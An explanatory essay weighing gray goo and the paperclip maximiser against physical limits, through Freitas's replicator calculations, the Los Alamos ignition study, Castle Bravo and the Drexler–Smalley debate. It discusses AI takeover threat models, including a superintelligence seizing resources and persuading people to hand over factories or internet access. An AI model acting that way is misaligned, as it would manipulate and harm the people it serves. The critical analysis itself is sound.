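# Gray goo, the paperclip maximiser and the charge that AI-risk thought experiments ignore real-world limits

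## What these thought experiments are and what critics say they leave out

Gray goo and the paperclip maximiser are the two best-known thought experiments about technology running out of control. In both, a machine built for an ordinary purpose ends up consuming the living world. People who warn about advanced technology cite these cases. People who find the warnings overblown cite them too, usually as examples of arguments that ignore limits on energy, materials and time.

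The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the name "gray goo" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book is about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects by using tiny machines to place atoms or molecules one by one. Some of these machines would be self-replicators, which make copies of themselves from materials around them, as bacteria do. Gray goo refers to runaway self-replicators that consume living matter. Robert Freitas later calculated how fast they could spread, assuming someone had built them.

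The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser in 2003. It is an imagined superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, and its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no malice towards people, but it turns them and the rest of the Earth into paperclips because it can use their atoms as material.

Two general claims usually accompany the story. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with different final goals will seek similar means, such as resources and survival. In the story, superintelligence often arises through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs an even better one. If that process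 keeps speeding up, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. A single self-replicator with a doubling time of one hour would have about a thousand descendants after ten hours and about a trillion after forty, provided that supplies keep up. In the fortieth hour, the swarm needs as much new material, and as much energy to work it, as in the previous thirty-nine hours combined. An input that falls behind becomes a bottleneck, which limits the speed of the whole process however much the other inputs grow.

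### Possibility claims and forecasts

A thought experiment is an imagined case that someone uses to test a claim or separate two ideas, without carrying the case out. Erik Larson, a writer on AI, recalls some famous examples in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026). Leibniz imagined a thinking machine large enough to walk around inside, like a mill, and argued that a visitor would find only parts pushing against each other, never a perception. Einstein, at sixteen, wondered what the world would look like to someone running alongside a beam of light. Nobody can build that machine or run that fast, but the thought experiments don't require it. Leibniz wanted to separate mechanism from perception, and he could do that with an impossible machine.

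Cases like Leibniz's support a possibility claim, which states that something could happen or that one thing can exist without another, with no probability attached. The paperclip maximiser can also support such a claim. Someone who wants to show only that a machine could have great intelligence without decent goals may assume it has all the factories it needs, because the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

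Factories matter a great deal to a forecast, which is a claim about how likely something is or when it will happen. Making paperclips takes steel, which takes ore, furnaces and power, and either people or equipment built by the machine must dig the mines. Any of these may be the bottleneck, which affects the odds of a takeover as well as its date. A takeover that lasts forty hours leaves nobody time to respond, but one that has to wait for new mines and power stations lasts years, so people can notice it and interfere.

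### The charge

The charge is that a scenario assumes physical and logistical limits will be overcome but doesn't show how. José Luis Ricón makes it most directly in *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on his blog, Nintil. He divides the standard argument for an AI catastrophe into steps: advanced AI is possible and will arrive, its goals will bring it into competition with us for resources, and it will win. He finds that researchers have written a lot about the earlier steps but little about the last, which they often assert "without much detail". Instead, they point to self-replicating nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement and superhuman persuasion. Ricón finds such scenarios hard to reason about because he keeps thinking that their ingredients "possibly run into physical limitations that deserve more thought".

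He also separates limits in principle from limits in practice. Physics limits how much computation a given volume of matter can do, but heat, the movement of data in and out, and the properties of available materials may keep a real computer far below that limit. The theoretical limit is of little use in the near future if approaching it requires a black hole.

Ricón still takes AI risk seriously. He considers an AI without nanotechnology, self-improvement or superhuman persuasion, but with fast reactions, perfect memory and better planning than ours, and finds "plenty of risk just with these". He questions what the more extravagant stories can prove. He quotes Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, who granted in 2019 that "toy thought experiments like the paper clipper example" have some force but doubted how much they count as evidence.

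Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made a similar point humorously in a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He reduces Bostrom's argument to six premises: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, many other kinds of mind are possible, computers can still get much smaller and faster, an artificial mind would run at electronic speed, and it would want to improve itself. All six are about minds and computers. Factories appear only in a later passage, reprinted by the blog (Roughly) Daily (2023), where the machine talks people into giving it factories, custom DNA or an internet connection, and "things get very sci-fi very quickly". Cegłowski admits that this is a caricature, but critics do lose patience at the step from a very clever program to large amounts of rearranged matter.

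Larson makes a broader objection in Engelsberg Ideas, arguing that thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser reveal less about AI than about "our own intuitions and fears". A complete account of the mines and furnaces required would answer Ricón, but it probably wouldn't satisfy Larson, because he distrusts imagined cases as a guide to real machines.

In September 2026 the question "how, exactly?" reached the general press. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported for the news site Axios that questions about "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, were rising after a warning from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Two weeks later an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), went through the possibilities and mentioned the planet of paperclip factories. It quoted Juan Andrés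 Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissing the arguments as "sci-fi", and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly. Coxon came close to Ricón's complaint when he said he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

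### Would an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Cegłowski opened his talk with a runaway scenario that physicists managed to settle. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused. The energy released would heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, and the reaction would spread around the planet. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of such a chain reaction was very low. The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945. A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the theory in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602.

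The three physicists compared the rate at which fusion heats the air with the rate at which the hot air loses energy. Two nitrogen-14 nuclei can fuse and break up into a magnesium-24 nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Nuclei also pass some of their energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays when charged particles deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it is above 1, the hot region loses more energy than fusion supplies, so it cools and the burning stops.

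Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed a high rate. In the more alarming version of the calculation, two nuclei fused whenever they touched, and every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, concludes that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

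The margin was thinner than that sentence suggests. The safety factor falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees. But as Wiescher and Langanke note, a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the safety factor is enormous. The hot region would also need a radius of at least about 57 metres to keep itself hot, because alpha particles travel that far through air at the extreme temperature before losing their energy. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take on the order of a million kilograms of fissile material, even at perfect efficiency.

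Later work widened the safety margin. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing reaction rates, and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Bethe reached the same conclusion by a different argument in an old article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put back online (Bethe 2020). He reasoned that the material around an exploding atomic bomb stays far cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, which is about 20 million degrees, so nuclear reactions there must be rarer than in stars, which themselves burn slowly. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that a planetary explosion would require an ocean with twenty times its actual share of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

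People still quote three in a million as the risk that the physicists accepted. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces the figure to an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, and points out that LA-602 gives no probability, nor any result from which one could be derived. Bethe, whom Kent consulted through an intermediary, thought Compton had produced the number "off the top of his head". The report describes a mechanism, a limit on that mechanism and a calculation showing that the limit applies. It ends with a request for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support.

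Cegłowski himself contrasts AI with the Los Alamos physicists' prediction, which they could trust because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable equations for a superintelligence, so confident forecasts of either doom or safety are hard to justify.

### Castle Bravo

Even where the laws of physics are well understood, a calculation can be badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

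Bates and Chadwick (2024), who both work at Los Alamos, reject the usual explanation, which is that the designers ignored a reaction in the fuel. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly overlooked what the common one, lithium-7, would add. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* reports that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, according to calculations with the laboratory's modern codes. A colleague at the rival Livermore laboratory got similar results with different codes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) relies on the usual explanation when it uses the test as a dramatic case of a model that was too narrow. That explanation's popularity is understandable, because the known rate at which lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954, just after the test.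 Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the calculations, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

The argument that Ord and colleagues built around the test survives the loss of the lithium story. A calculated risk, they point out, holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

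P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Allowing for error also lowers alarming forecasts. If an argument makes disaster nearly certain, any doubt about the argument reduces the probability.

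LA-602 was less exposed to this problem than the Bravo prediction, which was a best estimate and could err in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted a bound, so they set each doubtful number on the dangerous side, and correcting those numbers when the measurements came in made the conclusion safer.

Other runaway scenarios can be examined in the same way as the burning atmosphere. For each one, we can ask what it assumes at the start, what mechanism carries it from one step to the next, which limit (energy, materials, experiment or time) would constrain it first, and whether anyone has calculated or measured that limit. We can also ask how defenders reply. Some say that one can foresee a chess master's win without foreseeing the moves.

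## How fast gray goo could spread if the machines existed

Drexler described gray goo in only a few lines of *Engines of Creation*. He imagined artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than a solar cell, crowding out real plants and covering the Earth with foliage that nothing can eat. Artificial "bacteria" able to digest anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler meant the name to convey that machines able to wipe out life might win in an evolutionary sense and still be less inspiring than crabgrass, not to describe their colour or texture.

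Earlier in the book, Drexler estimated how fast such a machine could copy itself, in a passage that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). He added up the parts of a simple replicator, including a small computer, and got fewer than 150 million atoms. To be safe, he assumed a billion. Placing a million atoms a second, the machine would finish a copy in a thousand seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. One machine in a bottle of chemicals would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if the chemicals lasted. Drexler noted that the chemicals would run out long before then, but he didn't work out where a shortage of raw material, or any other limit, would stop machines loose in a forest.

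*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) assumes that the machines exist, which many chemists dispute, and examines what would slow them down. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for eating the biosphere. He was then a research scientist at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, and the computer scientist Bill Joy had just alarmed readers of *Wired* with an article about self-replicating machines.

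### Growth and spread

Freitas started from a smaller machine than Drexler's. It has two arms, a simple computer and about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kg and takes roughly 100 seconds to copy itself. He assumed that the goo would grow until it had used up the carbon in living things, when it would weigh about 1.2×10¹⁵ kg. Reaching that mass from a single machine takes about 109 doublings.

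Freitas put the time at 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. His formula assumes that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is finished. If a machine had to be complete before it could help, 109 doublings at 100 seconds each would take about three hours. He also considered arms moving a hundred times faster, which would cut the total to 76 seconds, but thought this was probably unachievable because such arms would run hot and make mistakes.

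Ordinary biology produces figures that sound about as absurd as two or three hours. *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes when nutrients are plentiful, according to *Green goo is plausible*, an essay on engineered organisms. At that rate, one bacterium's descendants would outweigh all other life within a day and a half. They never do, because bacteria can digest only some kinds of living matter and need the right temperature and acidity. Freitas's imaginary machine differs from a bacterium mainly in that it can consume anything alive.

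It also has to reach its food. Drifting machines travel at about the speed of the wind, which Freitas took to be 10 metres per second. He estimated the minimum time to cover the planet as

t = √(4πR² / N) / v,

where R is the Earth's radius, N is the number of release sites and v is the wind speed. The quantity 4πR² is the Earth's surface area. Dividing it by N gives the patch that each site has to cover, and the square root gives the rough width of that patch. From one site, the goo needs about 30 days. From a hundred evenly spaced sites it needs three days, and from a million it needs 40 minutes.

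Freitas concluded that dispersal is no real obstacle because aircraft could scatter the seeds beforehand, which is true of an attack. A leak from a single laboratory, however, would take weeks to spread around the world, and its growth would probably stop being exponential early on. Once the machines in the middle of a patch have used up the material around them, only those at the edge can multiply. If the edge advances at a steady speed, the area grows with the square of the time, which is far slower than doubling every 100 seconds.

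### What the goo would eat

Gray goo would threaten the living surface of the Earth much more than the rock beneath it, because rock contains very little energy. Natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre of rock, and Freitas estimated that working nanomachines need at least a hundred thousand watts per cubic metre. Living matter supplies both carbon and fuel. An average square metre of land has about 10 kg of it, which holds ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in an eight-hour day. Oxygen wouldn't run short, because burning the whole biosphere would use about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air.

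Some other elements are scarcer. Sulphur makes up between 3.65% and 7.98% of the nanomachine designs that Freitas examined, but only about 0.2% of the human body, which he used as a stand-in for living matter. A machine would have to process 19 to 41 times its ideal amount of food to collect enough sulphur, so he multiplied the copying time by the same factor. At the slow end, one copy takes 4,100 seconds and 109 doublings take just over five days, which is still consistent with Drexler's "matter of days".

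The sulphur shortage also limits how much goo the machines could make from living matter, though Freitas didn't calculate that limit. If all living matter has as little sulphur as the human body, it would supply enough for only 10% to 22% of the planned mass of goo, and the machines would have to extract the rest from soil and rock. But the sulphur figures come from designs for a motion controller, a pump and a gear. None of these is a replicator, and someone designing one would have good reason to use less sulphur. Freitas applied the result only to "current primitive designs".

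His candidate for the highest near-term risk was a simple replicator that might live on one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt, rather than on everything. Roads run nearly everywhere, and traffic would carry the machines from one road to the next.

### Waste heat

Freitas considered heat the tightest limit. Machines that take molecules apart and build something from the pieces give off heat, and a biosphere's worth of them would give off a great deal. If they worked too fast, the heat would cook the organic matter they consume. Above 373 K (100°C) water boils, so the machines would lose the solutions in which they do their chemistry. Glucose caramelises at 433 K, and wood can catch fire at around 500 K.

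He simplified the problem by looking at the last doubling, when half of the biosphere is already goo and the machines convert the other half. The shortest time this can take without heating the Earth above a chosen temperature is

t = E / (2.8×10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75×10¹⁷).

Here t is the time in seconds, E is the heat released during the last doubling, in joules, and T is the highest temperature allowed, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The term 2.8×10⁷ T⁴ is the power, in watts, that the Earth radiates into space at temperature T. A warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and the number in front combines the Earth's area with how well its surface radiates. The sun already supplies 1.75×10¹⁷ watts, so the bracket is the extra power the Earth can shed without getting hotter than T. Dividing E by that power gives t.

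For E, Freitas used Drexler's figure of about 100 million joules per kilogram for machines whose designers haven't tried hard to save energy. Multiplying this by the 5×10¹⁵ kg of living matter on Earth gives 5×10²³ joules.

With no goo, the equation balances at about 281 K, somewhat colder than the real Earth because Freitas left out greenhouse gases. If the goo is allowed to warm the planet by 4°C, to 285 K, the Earth radiates about 1.85×10¹⁷ watts, only 10¹⁶ more than it receives from the sun. Radiating away 5×10²³ joules at 10¹⁶ watts takes 5×10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. At 300 K the surplus is five times larger, and the last doubling takes about four months.

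Freitas repeated the calculation for more efficient machines. These are some of his times for the last doubling, converted from seconds:

| Highest temperature allowed | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Heat doesn't limit the goo's growth at first. With a limit of 300 K and machines that dissipate 100 MJ/kg, the goo can double every 100 seconds until it weighs 5×10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of all living matter, which takes under three hours. It then releases as much heat as the Earth can shed, so each further doubling must take twice as long as the one before. About 17 doublings remain before the goo has consumed all living matter. The last takes nearly four months, and together they take about twice that, or roughly seven months.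 The 20 months in Freitas's abstract cover only the last doubling. Including the earlier doublings would bring the total to more than three years.

However, E is more heat than the biosphere could supply. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, only a fifth of the heat his goo gives off in its last doubling. The machines could get the rest of their energy from sunlight, but sunlight warms the Earth whether or not a machine uses it first, and the equation already counts it. On biomass alone, machines this wasteful would run out of fuel before they finished. Any that did finish would release at most a fifth of E, so their last doubling at 285 K would take no more than about four months.

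Plants grow back, so there is a limit to how slowly gray goo could spread and still outpace regrowth. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the biosphere each year to do so. He concluded that infrared satellites would detect the heat from fast-spreading goo, and that goo slow enough to stay cool would leave time to respond. Every scenario he examined seemed to allow early detection and then "rapid deployment of effective defensive instrumentalities".

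### The replies of May 2000

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, replied to Freitas on the Extropians mailing list, whose members had already spent much time war-gaming gray goo. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to the debate but objected to most of the conclusions Freitas had drawn from them.

He pointed out that the 20-month figure applies only if the goo limits warming to avoid detection. He imagined someone saying, "Hey, we just lost New York," and being told that it couldn't be goo because the temperature had hardly changed. Without that limit, the goo could run hotter and consume the planet sooner.

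Finney also objected to the 100 MJ/kg. Freitas's own figure for plants is 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, so he was assuming that advanced nanotechnology would be less efficient than plants. At 10 MJ/kg, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. The comparison with plants is shaky, since 38 MJ is close to the chemical energy in glucose per kilogram of carbon, and Freitas may have counted energy that plants store as energy they waste. Finney's main point, that the estimated time is directly proportional to a number Freitas had to guess, doesn't depend on this comparison.

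Robert Bradbury, who had commented on the paper before publication and prepared the web version, defended the guess. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), he argued that early nanotechnology would be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve. He also knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and highly efficient. Living cells move most molecules by diffusion, which produces little heat but is slow, and moving them faster uses energy. In another reply he added that machines much more efficient than plants would have to work more slowly than plants. His argument is a good reason to doubt the 17-minute figure in the table, which requires machines a thousand times more efficient than Drexler's ordinary estimate with no loss of speed. It is a weaker reason to reject 10 MJ/kg, for which Bradbury offered no calculation.

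Finney's next post argued that heat, though it may slow the goo, would also kill everything else. He supposed that someone had scattered billions of seeds in advance, perhaps as dust, and that they all started growing together. He estimated that the goo's heat output would need only six or seven doublings to go from warming the Earth by 4°C to bringing it to the boiling point of water. Freitas's equation gives about five doublings, and either figure would leave defenders around ten minutes.

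Heating the planet would take longer than that, because the equation gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle, and air takes time to warm. On Freitas's figures, burning the whole biosphere would warm the whole atmosphere by only about 20°C, so goo that lived on biomass couldn't boil the planet. It could still burn the surface, since the machines and their food would heat up by about 5,000 degrees if all the heat stayed in them. The same delay weakens the case for an alarm based on global temperature. Warming all the air by 4°C takes a fifth of the energy in the biosphere, and fast goo would have burnt that much by the time the average temperature had risen.

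Catching fast goo would therefore mean looking for local hot spots, as Freitas recommended. Bradbury thought this quite practical. Deserts, oceans and the Arctic contain too little food for the goo to grow evenly, so it would grow in patches, and a network of briefcase-sized chemical sensors could detect changes in air and water well before the planet had warmed by 4°C. Defenders could then destroy the outbreaks from space or the ground. According to a follow-up in the same thread, this might work against a few hundred hot spots but could not work against billions. Better sensors would not gain much time, because an hour earlier the goo would be far too small to detect.

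### Seeing it and stopping it

Finney thought defence would be harder than detection, whereas Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy. Freitas argued that defenders can build their machines in advance, that those machines don't have to copy themselves during a fight, and that a complicated device is easier to wreck than to make. For close surveillance he proposed about 10²¹ monitoring robots that would enter every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Together they would fit into 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, a small part of the world's electricity.

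Freitas had given the defenders machines that can inspect every cell on the planet and the attackers machines that are less efficient than grass. Finney considered such inspection among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology anyone could imagine, and said gray goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone built it. Bradbury replied that both sides should have about the same level of technology, and that simple heat and gas sensors would come first. He admitted that he was shocked on first reading, when he thought that 20 months was much too fast and that we were all doomed. He changed his mind after considering what prepared defenders might do, such as using neutron beams, lines of radioactive waste and, as a last resort, nuclear weapons.

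Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, sided with Finney. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, doubted that military replicators would "wait around passively to be swept up into neat little nets". He compared Freitas's analysis to studying a computer's transistors, finding that the machine almost always rejects a wrong password, and concluding that the internet is secure, even though an intelligent attacker would look for another way in.

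Peter McCluskey read Finney's criticisms and added his own on a different mailing list, in *New paper on Grey Goo problem* (McCluskey, 2000). He pointed out that Freitas had calculated the heat from turning the biosphere into machines, and that killing it might generate much less. He imagined a replicator that turns 10% of the local biomass into copies of itself and keeps the other 90% in a "stomach" to digest later. This kills just as much, but can spread about ten times faster. Combined with Finney's 10 MJ/kg, it reduces the time from seven months to a little over two days, not counting the energy needed to cut up the biomass. McCluskey said the calculation should start from the least energy needed to disable living matter. He also suggested that the goo could move heat away from its leading edge into areas it had already eaten, but he didn't work out how much this would help.

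Freitas had considered a similar case in his section on deliberate attacks, where the machines multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. He calculated that 5×10¹² of them, weighing about 40 grams in total, could kill a person in one second by drilling through tissue. A milligram of them would take about 60 years. Defence against this kind of attack depends on finding the machines while they are few, and the global heat limit helps little. McCluskey wasn't convinced that finding them would be enough, because people often detect wildfires, epidemics and invasions early and still fail to stop them.

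### Gray dust

One scenario in Freitas's paper avoids the heat limit almost completely. He imagined airborne replicators, or "aerovores", made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. They would take these elements from the air and run on sunlight, which would have warmed the Earth anyway. Each would be a little over half a micron across, with a graphite shield against ultraviolet light taking up most of its volume. It could copy itself in about 46 minutes.

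Starting from one machine, the dust would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and virtually all of it after 2.0 days. People watching for a dimming sun would have about three and a half hours between those points. Growth would then level off because the machines would shade one another. By then they would have used only about 0.2% of the carbon in the atmosphere.

The two-day figure leaves out the time needed for dispersal. The wind would take about a month to carry the dust around the world from a single release site, so the sky would go dark in two days only if someone had already spread the seeds widely. Freitas also thought it would be very difficult to build a replicator from those four elements alone.

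As a defence, he proposed a net made of robots. Aircraft or rockets would lift 88 kg of them from each of a million sites, roughly one per town. The robots would link into a mesh with holes less than half a micron wide and sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day, perhaps several times. They would also have to deal with the trillions of machines inside birds, insects and human lungs. Finney called the dust "an amazingly virulent threat", found the net unpromising and hoped that nobody could build the machines.

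### Which limits hold

Freitas chose his most important number, 100 MJ/kg, because he thought it likely, whereas the physicists who studied the burning atmosphere chose values that would overstate the danger. More efficient machines would spread faster than his estimate. Yudkowsky found the same fault in the gray dust calculation, where Freitas assumed that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. That assumption is cautious for proving that such machines could work, but it leads to an underestimate of how fast they could possibly spread.

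The 20 months therefore isn't a minimum warning time. Fuel alone shortens the last doubling to about four months, and it would be shorter if the goo ran hotter or left most of its food undigested. Freitas's confidence in the defence doesn't follow from his heat calculation. Joy called a planetary shield of defensive nanomachines "outlandishly dangerous", and by 2004 Freitas and Merkle were saying that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

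The link between speed and heat holds up much better. Machines that live on biomass must release heat as they work, and converting the biosphere in an afternoon would release an enormous amount unless they were extraordinarily efficient. Drexler's "matter of days" would require machines that were efficient or that killed without digesting, and someone would have to release them at many sites, because a single escaped machine would depend on the wind to spread. How efficient a replicator could be depends on its design, and in 2000 nobody had a complete design for one.

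## Whether gray goo machines could be built, and how Drexler came to play down the danger

In April 2000, an essay in *Wired* made it a public question whether anyone could build the machines that Freitas took for granted. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines are more dangerous than bombs because they can copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, "but one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, putting mass destruction within reach of small groups. He quoted Drexler's gray goo passage and warned that a simple laboratory accident could start it.

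Physicists had once persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of circuits, had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers, Drexler's machines for building things out of molecules, was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

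The charge of ignoring real-world limits fits Joy's forecast well. He expected molecular switches to lead to assemblers mainly because profits from molecular electronics would pay for the rest of the research, but a molecule that works as a switch can't gather materials or build anything. The twenty years passed without an assembler. Joy also wrote, as a reason for caution, that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things, which is an equally good reason to doubt his date.

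He proposed "relinquishment", giving up research that was too dangerous, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He didn't want to wait for clearer signs, because he thought the last step to a self-replicator might come suddenly.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, thought there was nothing to relinquish because such machines could not be built. He had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules, and he campaigned for public funding of nanoscience. In 2001 he wrote a sentence that Freitas and Merkle call a classic: "Self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world."

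Smalley gave two objections to building things atom by atom. The first was that a chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so a machine would need a finger for each, and the fingers, which are also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit around the reaction site. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to one may not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley's conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Freitas and Merkle point out that these are objections to building things by positioning molecules mechanically, not to self-replication as such.

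Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003. Baum (2003) introduced it, along with three more letters between the two men, in *Chemical & Engineering News*, under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded without help. He added that living cells already do this kind of work without fingers, using enzymes, which speed up particular reactions, and ribosomes, which build proteins.

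Smalley accepted Drexler's example of enzymes and ribosomes but argued that it weakened Drexler's case, because they work in water. A machine that relied on them would need water and nutrients inside it and some way to replace damaged parts. It could make little that living things can't, and it couldn't make steel or silicon crystals. If Drexler wanted something as selective as an enzyme that worked without water, Smalley said, he was relying on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Smalley asked him to describe it.

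In reply, Drexler described a factory where conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together, a process he called machine-phase chemistry. Molecules that never meet can't react, so controlling their positions would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected the arms to perform millions of steps a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. He noted that chemists can already make diamond, metals and semiconductors, and said mechanical control would let them combine these materials precisely. He referred Smalley to his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, for the supporting analysis.

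Smalley wasn't persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Getting the right one means guiding many atoms at once, which takes something very like an enzyme. He suspected that a robot arm could reliably perform very few reactions. He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". He had just spoken to about 700 Houston school students, and nearly half of the 30 essays he read beforehand assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

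By the second letter, the argument had moved from fingers to how many reactions an arm could perform and how often it would make mistakes. The letters contain no experiment that bears on either question. The error rate matters because if a machine places the billion atoms of Drexler's 1986 replicator one at a time and makes one mistake in a million, every copy has about a thousand faults. Theory led Drexler to expect far fewer errors, but Smalley's experience of chemistry made him doubt it.

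Six months later, in a letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. That weakens Smalley's claim of impossibility, but a chemist can reject the argument about water and still doubt that the arms would work. Smalley's argument also doesn't fully support his conclusion, because even if he was right about water, it wouldn't rule out a water-based replicator. Such a replicator would have the weaknesses of a living thing, but some living things are very dangerous.

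### Drexler sets gray goo aside

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) records that many participants at a workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The final report, in July 2004, made the more cautious judgement that such machines were too far in the future to concern regulators.

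By then Drexler was also playing down the danger. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that useful manufacturing needs no free-living replicator. A machine loose in a forest has to find and break down raw materials, power itself and carry everything needed to make a copy. A factory can stay in one place and take in power and prepared materials, with each part doing one job. Production can still grow exponentially because one factory can build another, but a factory stops working if its supplies are cut off.

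In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, written for *Times Higher Education*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had sketched a worst case in 1986 because he feared the promise of nanotechnology would blind people to its risks. He hadn't expected swarms of "nanobugs" to take over the public's idea of the subject. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave the risks out, but he regretted the catchy name and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He also wished he had described desktop factories sooner, so that people would have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

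Drexler now called gray goo "an obsolete distraction", but he wrote that physical law doesn't forbid runaway replication. He argued that nobody has an incentive to do the difficult engineering it would take. This is a good answer to Joy's laboratory accident, since a factory that can't feed itself can't escape and spread by mistake, but it is much weaker against someone who wants to destroy things. Drexler himself thought the main danger was what people choose to do with nanotechnology, though replicators were only one of the things they might build.

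### The chemical case against nanobots

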